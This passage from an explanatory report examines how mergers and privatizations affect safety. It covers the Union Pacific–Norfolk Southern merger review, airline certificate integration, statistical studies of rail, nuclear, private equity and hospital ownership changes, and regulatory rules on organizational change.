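For most programs, the companies intend to extend Union Pacific's methods to Norfolk Southern and add the best of Norfolk Southern's practices. Using one set of methods avoids the confusion BNSF had with two. Yet Norfolk Southern has spent the past few years rebuilding its safety programs after one of its trains derailed and released toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. It hired consultants from the nuclear industry, adopted all 18 of their main recommendations and increased its field safety staff from four to 26.

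It also lets some employees report close calls confidentially and guarantees that the reports will not lead to discipline. Reason thought a good reporting system needed this kind of just culture. Union Pacific expects to join the program and extend it to the combined railroad, but the dates depend on a final agreement with the FRA.

Union Pacific's employees may not speak up easily. According to an Atlanta Journal-Constitution report relayed by the BLET, a union of locomotive engineers, federal regulators canceled a safety culture assessment at the company in 2024. They alleged that it had coached employees and threatened them with discipline. That year, Union Pacific had an outside company conduct a separate assessment, which sought the views of more than 27,000 employees. Union Pacific says it has since improved training and replaced equipment. Employees who feared discipline may not have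 been frank in either assessment.

Union Pacific's safety figures are nevertheless good. In 2024 it had the second-lowest injury rate among Class I railroads, and its derailment rate improved by 20%. The injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, as BP learned at Texas City, but derailments are closer to the accidents that people fear.

#### A job for life

Union Pacific promises that everyone who has a union job when the STB approves the merger will have one for life. A union of railroad mechanical workers signed an agreement on these terms in September 2026. The company says this gave the merger the support of most of the unions that represent the two railroads' employees. Other unions still oppose it, and the BLET quotes the Stop the Rail Merger Coalition calling it a bad deal for workers and consumers.

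The promise should help safety, because employees who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to leave during the changeover. In 1997, by contrast, Union Pacific paid experienced Southern Pacific workers to leave.

But workers who are guaranteed a job may still have to change roles or move. The companies say they will make any reductions through attrition or relocation, and Kim's research on acquired start-ups suggests that forced moves drive people out. The guarantee also covers only union jobs, so it does not protect the managers in Atlanta who write Norfolk Southern's operating rules. The combined company will have its headquarters in Omaha.

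About 8% of the two railroads' employees leave each year. If that rate stays the same after the merger and everyone is equally likely to leave, about 22% of the people who know the old rules will be gone by the end of the three-year integration. The railroad will be teaching the new rules to the experienced workers who remain while teaching the whole job to new hires.

The companies forecast that they will create about 2,400 jobs in safety-related categories over three years and abolish about 1,150. The new jobs are less certain than the cuts because they depend on winning freight from trucks, while most of the cuts follow from efficiencies that the railroad controls. The STB found the first application incomplete partly because of its growth claims. At an industry conference in November 2026, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern (2026) were still arguing that a simpler railroad would attract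 freight from trucks.

The job cuts most worth watching are in dispatching, where the companies expect to abolish 33 of 630 jobs, about 5%, as Norfolk Southern's dispatchers become as productive as Union Pacific's. The cut is small, and the companies say they will keep affected jobs until the related integration is finished. But higher productivity means more work for each dispatcher, and the investigators of the Devine collision had criticized Union Pacific for failing to manage dispatchers' workload.

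#### One less chance to comment

The public may see less of the safety review than it did for Conrail. The rule directs the FRA to finish its findings in time for the Surface Transportation Board's (STB's) draft environmental report, so that people can comment before the final version. For this merger, the STB has waived the draft and will instead provide more information at the start of the environmental review. This saves time, but people may not see the FRA's findings on the plan while they can still comment on them through the environmental review.

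### How airlines stay separate until they are ready

Airlines handle the same problem by delaying the combination. An American airline needs a certificate from the FAA, which approves its manuals, training and maintenance program. When one airline buys another, both normally keep their certificates at first and operate as two airlines with one owner. Each company's crews fly its own planes by its own manuals, with support from its own dispatchers and mechanics.

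Teams from both airlines compare the manuals, choose or write a single version, and train everyone to use it. They have to agree on matters ranging from how to maintain an engine to which pilot says which words when the landing gear comes up. FAA inspectors watch the work and check that people can follow the new procedures. When the inspectors are satisfied, the agency issues a single operating certificate for the whole company.

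Merging airlines usually need more than a year to get a single operating certificate. Delta and Northwest took about 14 months after their 2008 merger, as did United and Continental after theirs in 2010. Alaska Airlines bought Hawaiian Airlines on September 18, 2024, and received a single certificate about 13 months later, on October 29, 2025. Passengers may notice little change that day, because an airline can keep both brands, as Alaska did. Pilots from the two airlines also usually fly separately until their unions agree on how to combine the seniority lists.

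Giving crews a single manual does not erase their old habits. In a NASA study, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener observed airline flights, interviewed pilots and read accident and incident reports. They found that crews often departed from the prescribed way of using checklists, for example by running through items from memory or answering several at once.

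Degani and Wiener discussed how mergers can weaken checklist discipline. Pilots who have used one checklist thousands of times can answer it almost without thinking. A new one may put the same items in a different order or assign them to the other pilot, so pilots answer confidently at the wrong moment out of habit. Pilots may also resent a procedure from the company that bought theirs, and a checklist works only if both pilots take it seriously.

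#### Two accidents after mergers

Investigators cited a merger as a factor in the crash of Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth on August 31, 1988. The crew of the Boeing 727 tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. When the checklist reached the flaps, the first officer gave the usual answer, although the flaps were not set. A warning system also failed to sound. The plane crashed just beyond the runway, and 14 of the 108 people aboard died.

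The NTSB blamed the crew's poor discipline and the failed warning. It added that Delta had been slow to change its procedures, manuals, checklists and training after rapid growth and its merger with Western Airlines about 17 months before the accident. Delta left known weaknesses in place for too long, whereas Union Pacific put people to work across a merged railroad before they were ready.

The second accident happened on March 10, 1989, when an Air Ontario jet took off from Dryden, Ontario, with snow and ice on its wings and crashed into trees. Twenty-four of the 69 people aboard died. Air Ontario had been formed two years earlier by merging Austin Airways, which flew mostly in the remote north, with an earlier company also called Air Ontario, which ran scheduled flights farther south. The captain and first officer came from different sides of the merger.

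A commission of inquiry under Justice Virgil Moshansky examined the whole airline, not just the crew's decision to take off. It found that managers had been occupied with the merger and a pilots' strike while introducing the airline's first jets. The airline had not produced its own operating manual for the jet, so its pilots relied on manuals from two American airlines. But the jet was new to both halves of the company, and a badly prepared airline could have made the same mistake without a merger.

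The two accidents show that before FAA inspectors let two groups of pilots combine, they need to check whether the new manuals exist, whether crews have learned them, and whether crews follow them when nobody is testing. Both accidents are more than 35 years old, and neither shows that separate certificates are enough.

Airline mergers differ from railroad mergers mainly in when the regulator decides. The FRA approves a plan before the railroads combine and then monitors their progress, while the FAA withholds a single certificate until the airlines have done most of the work. A railroad that falls behind may therefore have already changed its rules, whereas an airline has to wait for its certificate. The FRA's existing rule lets it ask a railroad to amend its plan at any time, so it could narrow this gap by asking Union Pacific to show, one territory at a time, that crews and dispatchers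 know the new rules before using them.

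## Whether merged and privatized organizations have more accidents on average

Most researchers who have counted accidents at many organizations, including those that never had a disaster, found no increase after a change of owner, and some found a decrease. The crashes at Dallas–Fort Worth and Dryden both followed mergers, but other merged airlines have flown safely for years, so these two crashes can't show whether a change of owner usually makes accidents more likely.

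Few studies have tested whether merged or privatized organizations have more accidents. In 2007 Egan and colleagues reviewed research on how privatization had affected health and safety in any industry in the developed world since 1945. They screened more than 13,000 titles and found 11 usable studies. These provided no solid evidence that privatization raised injury rates, although the strongest study found more stress-related illness after a privatization that cut jobs. Egan and colleagues wrote that the debate had taken place "in an empirical void", a phrase quoted in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010). In 2006 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik reviewed 25 studies of transport deregulation, ten of them on aviation, and concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed safety.

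### Britain's railways

Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk at Imperial College London, wrote the OECD report and did the main research on British rail privatization. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, asked how many accidents there would have been if British Rail had continued and kept improving at its old rate. He fitted a curve to the accidents from 1967 to 1993 and extended it over the next ten years:

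expected accidents in year t = a × train-kilometers in year t × e^(bt)

Here a sets the overall level and b is the yearly rate of change. For fatal collisions and derailments, b was about −0.05, a fall of 5% a year.

| Accidents in Britain after privatization | Expected from the old trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a worker struck by a train | 319 | 209 |
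| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

Only the number of deaths in collisions and derailments was worse than expected, at 59 compared with about 40, because 31 people died in a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans saw no specific link between privatization and the severity of that accident, since British Rail would have been running the same types of train.

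The figures for individuals and for significant train accidents are convincing because the numbers are large and the differences are well beyond what chance would produce. The first row, which includes Hatfield, is much weaker evidence because it covers so few accidents that the number would have had to roughly double to stand out clearly from chance. Evans's figures make a very large deterioration unlikely, but privatization could have raised the risk of a fatal collision by a third without anyone being able to tell.

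The comparison also depends on how safe British Rail would have become without privatization. The privatized railway did better than the table suggests if British Rail had already made its easy improvements, but worse if new technology would have made British Rail safer even faster. In *The economics of railway safety*, Evans (2013) argued that the figures were strong evidence against the view that privatization had made safety worse, but did not claim that it had improved safety.

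The government strengthened regulation at the same time. The railway inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s and about 70 just before privatization, and by the mid-2000s the regulator was five or six times its 1980s size. Evans therefore measured the combined effect of privatization and much closer supervision. A government that sold its railways without hiring more inspectors might get a different result.

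Britain's later safety record is excellent. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counted no fatal collisions or derailments from 2008 through 2019. That run ended in August 2020, when a derailment at Carmont in Scotland killed three people. But by 2008 Network Rail had replaced Railtrack, and a new system was braking trains that passed red signals. Before that system, such trains had caused about four fatal accidents a decade.

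### Japan and the Amagasaki derailment

Japan divided its national railway into several companies in 1987 and sold shares in the largest ones over the following years. Evans applied the same method to collisions, derailments and train fires of any severity there from 1971 to 2006. There were 331 accidents after privatization, compared with the 452 expected if the earlier trend had continued.

Japan is a better test than Britain because the numbers are larger. Evans estimated that the accident rate fell by 18% at privatization, with a margin of error running from about a 38% fall to a 2% rise. A growing share of trains ran on the very safe high-speed lines, but excluding those lines did not change the conclusion. Privatization is therefore unlikely to have made ordinary train accidents much more common.

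But the privatized railway had one of Japan's worst rail disasters. On April 25, 2005, a commuter train belonging to JR West, one of the new companies, entered a curve near Amagasaki at about 72 miles per hour when the limit was about 43. It derailed and hit an apartment building, killing 107 people, including the driver, and injuring more than 500.

The 23-year-old driver was running more than a minute late after overshooting a station. JR West sent drivers who made such mistakes to retraining that many of them experienced as punishment. Government investigators concluded in 2007 that the driver had probably braked too late while listening to the conductor report the overshoot by radio and worrying about being sent for retraining. The line did not yet have equipment that would have slowed the train automatically. JR West competed with a private railway on the route, and its critics blamed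 the pressure to keep a tight timetable.

This was close to the opposite of the just culture that Reason recommended, and commercial pressure may well have contributed. But Evans's method gives Amagasaki the same weight as a derailment in which nobody was hurt. Japan's railways had nine train accidents in 2005, compared with roughly 15 implied by the old trend, so by this measure the year was safer than expected despite the disaster.

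Evans sensibly counted accidents instead of deaths, because one crash can account for a large share of a decade's deaths, as Ladbroke Grove did in Britain. Disasters also happened under state ownership. Two collisions on Japan's national railway, in 1962 and 1963, each killed about 160 people. His study is good evidence of how often trains crash, but it can't show whether privatization made rare catastrophes more likely.

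### Nuclear plants with new owners

American nuclear plants offer a better comparison because only some of them changed owners. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold or transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that these companies would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, and less radiation exposure among workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

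The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in this research's data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Their results cast doubt on the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but don't suggest that the sales made them more dangerous.

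Hausman attributed the improvement to financial incentives. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers even if a reactor performed badly, whereas the new owners lost income whenever a reactor stopped. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, put the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000. At that rate, a ten-day shutdown would cost nearly $29 million, which gave owners a reason to spend money on maintenance that could prevent one.

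The same incentive can also discourage an owner from stopping a reactor to inspect it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressurized water. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, was formed by a merger in 1997. It had persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it run the reactor about six weeks past the agency's requested inspection date. The hole had not caused an emergency shutdown, so it would not have appeared in a count of those shutdowns.

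Hausman acknowledged that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that she had assumed it rises and falls with smaller events. She also thought her results depended on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and might not apply to a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has less future income to protect.

### How Exelon ran a merged fleet

The sales also concentrated the industry, and by 2009 three companies controlled about a third of American nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation together were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

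An early draft of the study, Davis and Wolfram (2011), tried to separate the effect of the sales from the effect of belonging to a larger fleet. Each additional reactor that a company ran raised output at its other reactors by about half a percentage point, though the estimate was uncertain. The average reactor gained three or four other reactors in its fleet, which would explain less than 2 points of the roughly 10-point gain. Most of the gain came with the change from a regulated to a market owner, so mergers don't account for all of it. The sold reactors had also performed worse than the others before the sales, so they had more room to improve.

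The draft also found a slight drop in automatic emergency shutdowns. The drop could have been due to chance, but the data ruled out an increase of more than about 5%. Average staffing fell by 18% at the six sold plants with available figures and by 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few to prove much, but job cuts evidently do not always lead to worse operation.

Exelon, the largest of the fleet owners, shows how a merger could help. Unicom of Chicago and PECO of Philadelphia formed it in October 2000, according to Power Magazine, with 17 reactors and many different ways of running them. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, Exelon replaced these with a single management model, set out in a 173-page handbook and nearly 2,000 policies and procedures. For each of 26 areas, such as maintenance, chemistry or training, one manager at headquarters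 sets the standard for every plant, looks for plants that fall short and takes unresolved problems to more senior managers. BP, by contrast, disbanded the central group that wrote its safety standards after it merged with Amoco.

In January 2005, Exelon began running three reactors at Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey while planning to merge with the plants' owner. The plants had their third nuclear chief in three years, and regulators were concerned about whether employees felt free to report safety problems.

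Exelon sent about 30 people to fill key posts at the plants. A separate team of about 15 managed the changeover so that the plants' managers could concentrate on the reactors. The plants first dealt with 73 urgent matters. Specialists then compared each area with Exelon's standard before the plants adopted the whole model. The plants' output, which had fallen to 75% of the maximum in 2004, reached nearly 95% in 2006, and regulators closed their concerns that year. The merger was never completed, but the plants kept the model and continued to perform well.

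The article's author worked for the Exelon division that sells this model to other companies. Plants in such poor condition might also have improved under another capable operator, and high output does not show that a plant is safe. Still, the article describes features that were missing in several of the cases that ended in disaster, especially headquarters experts who could compare plants and insist on a standard.

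A company may not need a merger to get these benefits. World Nuclear News' *Fort Calhoun under new management* reports that a Nebraska public utility with a single reactor hired Exelon to handle day-to-day operations but kept ownership and the license. Exelon had told New Jersey regulators in 2005 that such a contract would not have been worthwhile for it without a merger, but it later offered these contracts as a business. It also kept expanding through mergers, and after merging with Constellation in 2012, it announced that it would bring five more reactors under its model.

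### Injuries after a company changes hands

The largest study of ownership and safety covers private equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) linked government injury records to 244 publicly traded companies bought out between 1997 and 2007. It compared more than 13,000 of their workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries.

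After the buyout, annual injuries per 100 employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11% to 15%. The decline began in the second year and was still present in the fourth.

Cohn and colleagues tested whether reported injuries fell after buyouts for reasons other than safer work. Government inspectors were less likely to find violations in surprise inspections after buyouts, which suggests that the new owners had not merely discouraged people from reporting injuries. Job cuts were concentrated at the safer workplaces, so eliminating the most dangerous jobs probably doesn't explain the drop. Executives told the researchers that they collected more information after a buyout and watched operations more closely.

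Buyers' choice of targets may also explain part of the improvement. Using Census Bureau data, Bai, Jin and Serfling (2018) found in *Management Practices and Mergers and Acquisitions* that well-managed companies tend to buy badly managed workplaces and then improve them. Two well-run companies have less to gain from merging.

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety worsened at American coal mines under publicly listed owners. The decline was concentrated at mines where productivity rose most and at mines whose previous private owner had strong ties to the local community. This is compatible with the results of Cohn and colleagues, who studied companies leaving the stock market. Perhaps pressure for quick results matters more than the change of owner, although both studies allow other explanations.

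Debt also seems to affect safety, since injuries fell less after buyouts that left a company with more debt. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) had already found that injury rates rise when a company borrows more or runs short of cash, and fall when it has cash to spare. Similarly, derailments on American railroads increased in the 1960s when struggling companies neglected their track, and safety improved after deregulation made the railroads more profitable. Regulators gained new powers in the same period, so higher profits cannot explain all of the improvement.

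### Hospital mergers

Hospitals are useful for this question because serious harm is common enough to count. In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues compared 246 American hospitals that other hospitals or health systems had acquired between 2009 and 2013 with nearly 2,000 that had not changed owner. Deaths within 30 days and readmissions did not change significantly. Patients' ratings of their care fell modestly, by about the same amount as a drop from the 50th to the 41st percentile nationally.

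The data were consistent with anything from a 0.20 percentage point fall in the death rate to a 0.14 point rise, so a large average increase is unlikely. A small increase would still matter, since a 0.14 point rise means 14 more deaths for every 10,000 patients.

The type of buyer again made a difference. In *JAMA* in 2023, Sneha Kannan, Joseph Dov Bruch and Zirui Song compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals. Hospital-acquired complications, such as falls and bloodstream infections, rose by about 25% relative to the other hospitals, but deaths did not rise. Oddly, injuries to workers fell after private equity buyouts while injuries to patients rose. The two studies cover different industries and years, but they are a reason not to assume that an owner who protects employees will also protect everyone else.

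### How many years of data it takes

A plant that could explode is much harder to study than a hospital, because most such plants never have a disaster. Suppose the chance of a major accident at a plant is 1% a year and a merger doubles it to 2%. Researchers want enough data to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which statisticians call 80% power, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%. The standard formula gives the number of plant-years they need, where one plant-year is one plant observed for one year:

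plant-years in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of an accident without and with a merger. If those chances are 0.01 and 0.02, each group needs 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 plant-years. Researchers would have to follow 100 merged plants and 100 others for 23 years, and would expect about 46 accidents at the merged plants and 23 at the others in that time.

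| Yearly chance of an accident without a merger | With a merger | Plant-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

By the end of 2009, the 48 American reactors had spent roughly 350 reactor-years under their new owners. With a comparison group of the same size, a study would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a doubling in annual risk per reactor from 1% to 2%, and the real risk of a reactor disaster is far below 1% a year. A finding of "no significant effect" on disasters therefore often means that the study had too little data to detect one.

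Because major accidents are rare, researchers often count more common events instead, such as injuries, emergency shutdowns or minor derailments. This works only if the common events have the same causes as the rare ones. Injuries often have different causes, as they did at Texas City. Minor derailments are probably a better guide to major ones, because a broken rail can cause either.

Elvik included only studies that counted injuries or deaths, because counts of minor incidents can mislead. He warned that reports of near-misses may rise because people have become more careful about reporting, as happened at British Airways.

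### What inquiries miss

Inquiries into accidents can trace how a budget cut left one operator alone at a control board, which nobody could learn from accident rates. But they are held only after disasters, so they leave out the merged refineries that did not explode.

The journalist Christian Wolmar studied the Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield train crashes in detail and argued that neither would have happened under British Rail. Evans thought this was plausible but insufficient, because British Rail might have had other accidents that privatization prevented. Nobody can investigate an accident that didn't happen, so case histories will always make change look worse than it is.

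Reorganizations are also so common that many accidents would follow one by coincidence. If companies reorganized at random, once every five years on average, about 70% of them would reorganize at least once in any six-year period. Even if reorganizing did no harm, investigators who looked back six years from each accident would therefore find a reorganization about 70% of the time.

Hindsight adds to the problem. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in a series of cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Members of an accident inquiry always know that the result was terrible,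 so they may judge the decisions that preceded it more harshly too.

The consultants' survey at Texas City and David Ventry's warning about Railtrack's maintenance avoid this bias because both came before the accidents. However, they do not show how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

### The bad cases inside a good average

The inquiries and the statistical studies can both be right, because the average risk can stay about the same while a few organizations become much more dangerous. Suppose 100 companies with the same risk of a major accident each go through a merger. Better management cuts the risk by 20% at 90 of them, and the risk triples at the other ten. The average risk rises by 2%, which is too little for any study to detect. Those ten companies would have about 29% of the accidents, and inquiries into them would correctly blame the mergers.

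Work at the cleaning company Packers Sanitation Services may have become more dangerous after the investment firm Blackstone bought it in May 2018. The campaign group PESP (2022) reported that federal inspectors had since investigated at least three deaths and four amputations among its workers. PESP opposes many private equity deals and did not show that the company had been safer before the purchase. Even if the work did become more dangerous, one such case would not contradict the fall in injuries that Cohn and colleagues found across hundreds of other buyouts.

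The average therefore helps little in judging a single merger. It is more useful to know how much the buyer has borrowed, whether it runs its existing plants well and how closely a regulator will watch the ones it acquires.

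## Reviewing a reorganization for safety before it takes effect

A company can examine its merger plan for safety problems before anyone changes jobs, even though it can't predict from accident averages whether the merger will go badly. Chemical plants already review equipment changes this way, under a procedure called management of change. An engineer who wants to replace a pump with a different model has to describe the change first, and colleagues check what could go wrong. An organizational change review extends this procedure to staffing, reporting lines, mergers and budgets.

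Britain's Health and Safety Executive observed in 2003 that companies often analyzed organizational changes less thoroughly than changes to the plant. It thought one reason was that they had no generally accepted method for analyzing organizational changes.

### From ten safety specialists to six

Suppose a company buys a second refinery, 60 miles from its first. Each refinery has a process safety group of five, and managers want to combine the two groups into one of six. The figures are invented, but the steps follow guidance from the HSE and the British nuclear industry.

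The reviewers begin by listing what the ten people do now. The job descriptions add up to 240 hours of work a week. A merged group could write one set of standards and reports instead of two, which would save 30 hours and leave 210. Each person has about 36 hours a week after leave and training, so six people would have 216 hours, which seems to be enough.

The reviewers then interview the ten and learn of another 50 hours of work that no job description lists, spent answering operators' calls and taking turns on emergency duty. The merger will also create extra work for about six months, because somebody has to combine the procedures and train successors.

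| Task | Hours a week now | Hours a week after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Review changes to equipment | 100 | 100 |
| Study hazards | 60 | 60 |
| Investigate leaks and near-misses | 30 | 30 |
| Write standards and reports | 50 | 20 |
| Answer operators' questions | 30 | 30 |
| Emergency duty and drills | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **290** | **260** |
| Combine procedures and train successors | 0 | 40, for six months |

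The work requires eight people in the long run and nine for the first six months. A team of six would be 44 hours a week short even after the transition. Managers could still choose six if they dropped or reassigned some tasks, but if they give emergency duty to the shift supervisors, the reviewers have to check the supervisors' workload too.

Next, the reviewers match each task to a named person and check that the person can do it. Suppose only two of the ten people can calculate whether a relief valve is large enough, and both plan to leave with severance pay. The new organization chart would show six filled positions, but none of those six people could do the calculation.

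Weekly totals are also a poor guide to emergencies, so the HSE advises companies to test the new arrangements against realistic scenarios. One scenario might be a leak at the first refinery at 2 a.m. while the second is restarting a unit. Each of the old groups had someone on call, but the merged group may have only one person, who could be an hour's drive from the leak.

The reviewers then set conditions for each stage of the change. For example, neither relief valve specialist leaves until a successor has done three sets of calculations under supervision, and the new on-call team has to pass a night drill at both refineries. Managers start tracking overtime and late equipment reviews before the merger so they have a baseline. They also decide in advance what would make them stop. For example, the refinery director postpones the next departures if more than 10% of reviews are late for two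 months running.

The HSE wants companies to be ready to reverse a change that turns out to be dangerous. This gets harder as the merger proceeds. A company can undo a new reporting line in a week, but it may never get back a specialist who has retired. It is therefore safer to combine procedures and reporting lines first and cut jobs last, although most of the savings come from job cuts.

### What American law covers

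OSHA's process safety standard requires American companies to review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. It does not mention mergers, staffing or budgets. In March 2007, after its investigation of Texas City, the CSB recommended that OSHA add all three.

OSHA replied that the standard already covered such changes when they affected a hazardous process. OSHA's *Management of Organizational Change* (2009), a memo to its regional offices, gives examples. If a plant cuts the number of operators, the rest may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the company has to review the change. A large cut in the maintenance budget may force a plant to test its equipment less often, which changes a procedure too. But companies don't have to review changes to corporate staff whose duties don't relate to operations or maintenance.

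Under OSHA's approach, BP would have had to review its decision to combine two control-board jobs at Texas City, but it could have argued that closing Amoco's process safety group in Chicago needed no review because the group worked at headquarters. The approach is also somewhat circular. A company has to review a budget cut only if the cut will alter a procedure, but it may need a review to find out whether the cut will do so.

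The CSB rejected OSHA's answer, objecting in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) that a memo is much less permanent than a regulation. The board also feared that a company could successfully contest a fine by arguing that the standard's text had given it no fair warning.

OSHA considered revising the standard to cover organizational change, and the CSB welcomed this, according to ISHN. But ISHN reported that by 2025, 20 years after the explosion, this was the only one of the board's 26 Texas City recommendations that nobody had carried out. *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* (Johnson, 2026) described the update as still a distant prospect in July 2026.

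The recommendation is unlikely to succeed soon. EPA (2026) proposed to cut requirements in its own chemical accident rule and bring it closer to OSHA's standard. A blog post, Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Issues 20th Anniversary Report on BP Texas City Refinery Disaster* (2025), suggested that the board accept the disagreement and close the case. The board may also be shut down. According to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026), the White House under President Trump has repeatedly tried to abolish it and Congress has refused. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* shows that the president has again proposed to end its funding.

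### State rules for refineries

California went further than OSHA after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, writing its own process safety rule for refineries. CalChamber Alert's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017) lists a plan for organizational change among the rule's main elements.

Washington State has a similar rule for refineries. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of organizational change*, a refinery must appoint a team to write an assessment before it cuts staffing, replaces senior posts with junior ones, changes shift lengths or increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more. The rule covers changes that last more than 90 days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response.

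Definite thresholds make the rule easier to enforce than OSHA's memo, but they leave gaps. Two successive increases of 14% would raise a person's responsibilities by 30% without either reaching the threshold. The rule's list also omits budget cuts that postpone repairs but don't change staffing.

Contra Costa County, where the Richmond refinery is located, has a broader rule. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024) requires a review before permanent staffing changes or a reorganization in operations, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response, and employees and their representatives must have a say.

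The oil industry sued California over the refinery rule in 2019. Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* quotes the industry's trade association calling the reforms "extreme measures". The industry challenged the rule as a whole, so the lawsuits are not good evidence of what refiners think of organizational reviews. The state has since proposed amendments and scheduled a public hearing for January 15, 2026, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*.

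### Licence Condition 36

Britain's nuclear sites have the strictest rule of this kind. Licence Condition 36 requires each operator to have enough money and staff to run its site safely, and to "control any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order an operator to halt a change, and the operator can't resume it without ONR's consent.

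Each operator keeps a nuclear baseline, a record of the posts, people and skills it needs for nuclear safety. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide written by the operators, calls the baseline a significant part of the "safety case for the organisation". The baseline should describe a fully capable organization rather than the smallest one that could run the site. In the refinery example, a baseline would have included the operators' questions and the emergency duty before anyone proposed a merger.

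Operators sort changes into categories by how much harm they could do if somebody planned or carried them out badly. They have to ignore any precautions they intend to take, since those might fail. In its 2024 guide to organizational change, ONR gives its inspectors examples:

- **Category 1** includes the merger or sale of a licensed site and changes that involve more than one site. The operator needs ONR's agreement before going ahead.
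- **Category 2** includes a significant cut in a safety team and new shift patterns. The operator tells ONR at least 20 working days in advance and has to wait if ONR wants to review the plan.
- **Categories 3 and 4** cover small or negligible effects. The operator records these changes in a register that inspectors can sample.

Operators could avoid scrutiny by dividing a large change into many small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". They are supposed to assess related changes together and choose the higher category in borderline cases. The condition also covers changes to the board. ONR gives the example of a head of safety losing their board seat, which leaves the directors without independent safety advice from one of their own members.

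The IAEA encourages other countries to do something similar. In 2003 its nuclear safety advisory group published INSAG-18, a report on how change can threaten safety at nuclear sites and how operators can control the danger. The IAEA's safety requirements also call on operators to identify and analyze organizational changes that could significantly affect safety.

The refinery example shows how far apart the different rules are.

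| Rules | Is a review compulsory before cutting ten posts to six? | Does a regulator have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's standard, as OSHA reads it | Only if the cut changes a procedure or another listed item | No |
| HSE guidance | No, but the HSE advises one | No, though the most hazardous sites may have to revise their safety reports |
| Washington State's refinery rule | Yes | No |
| Licence Condition 36, if the sites were nuclear | Yes | Yes, because two sites are involved |

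### Checking a plant before buying it

A staffing review usually comes after the buyer has agreed on a price and promised its investors savings, so industry guides to acquisitions recommend starting earlier. By 1998, the year BP merged with Amoco, American chemical manufacturers had a tool kit on safety during organizational change. In *Potential impacts to process safety management from mergers, acquisitions, downsizing, and re‐engineering*, Philley (2002) reexamined several accidents to see what part organizational change played and suggested ways to limit the harm. In 2010 the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group, published guidelines on evaluating a plant's process safety before a purchase and integrating it afterward.

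*The Importance of Process Safety Management in Post-Merger Integration* (Pettitt, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) cites those guidelines, which report that many buyers discovered process safety problems only after the purchase. Buyers routinely check for contaminated land because cleaning it up is expensive, but they often leave out process safety. Some only read the documents the seller puts online, while others tour the plant by minibus and see the equipment from the road.

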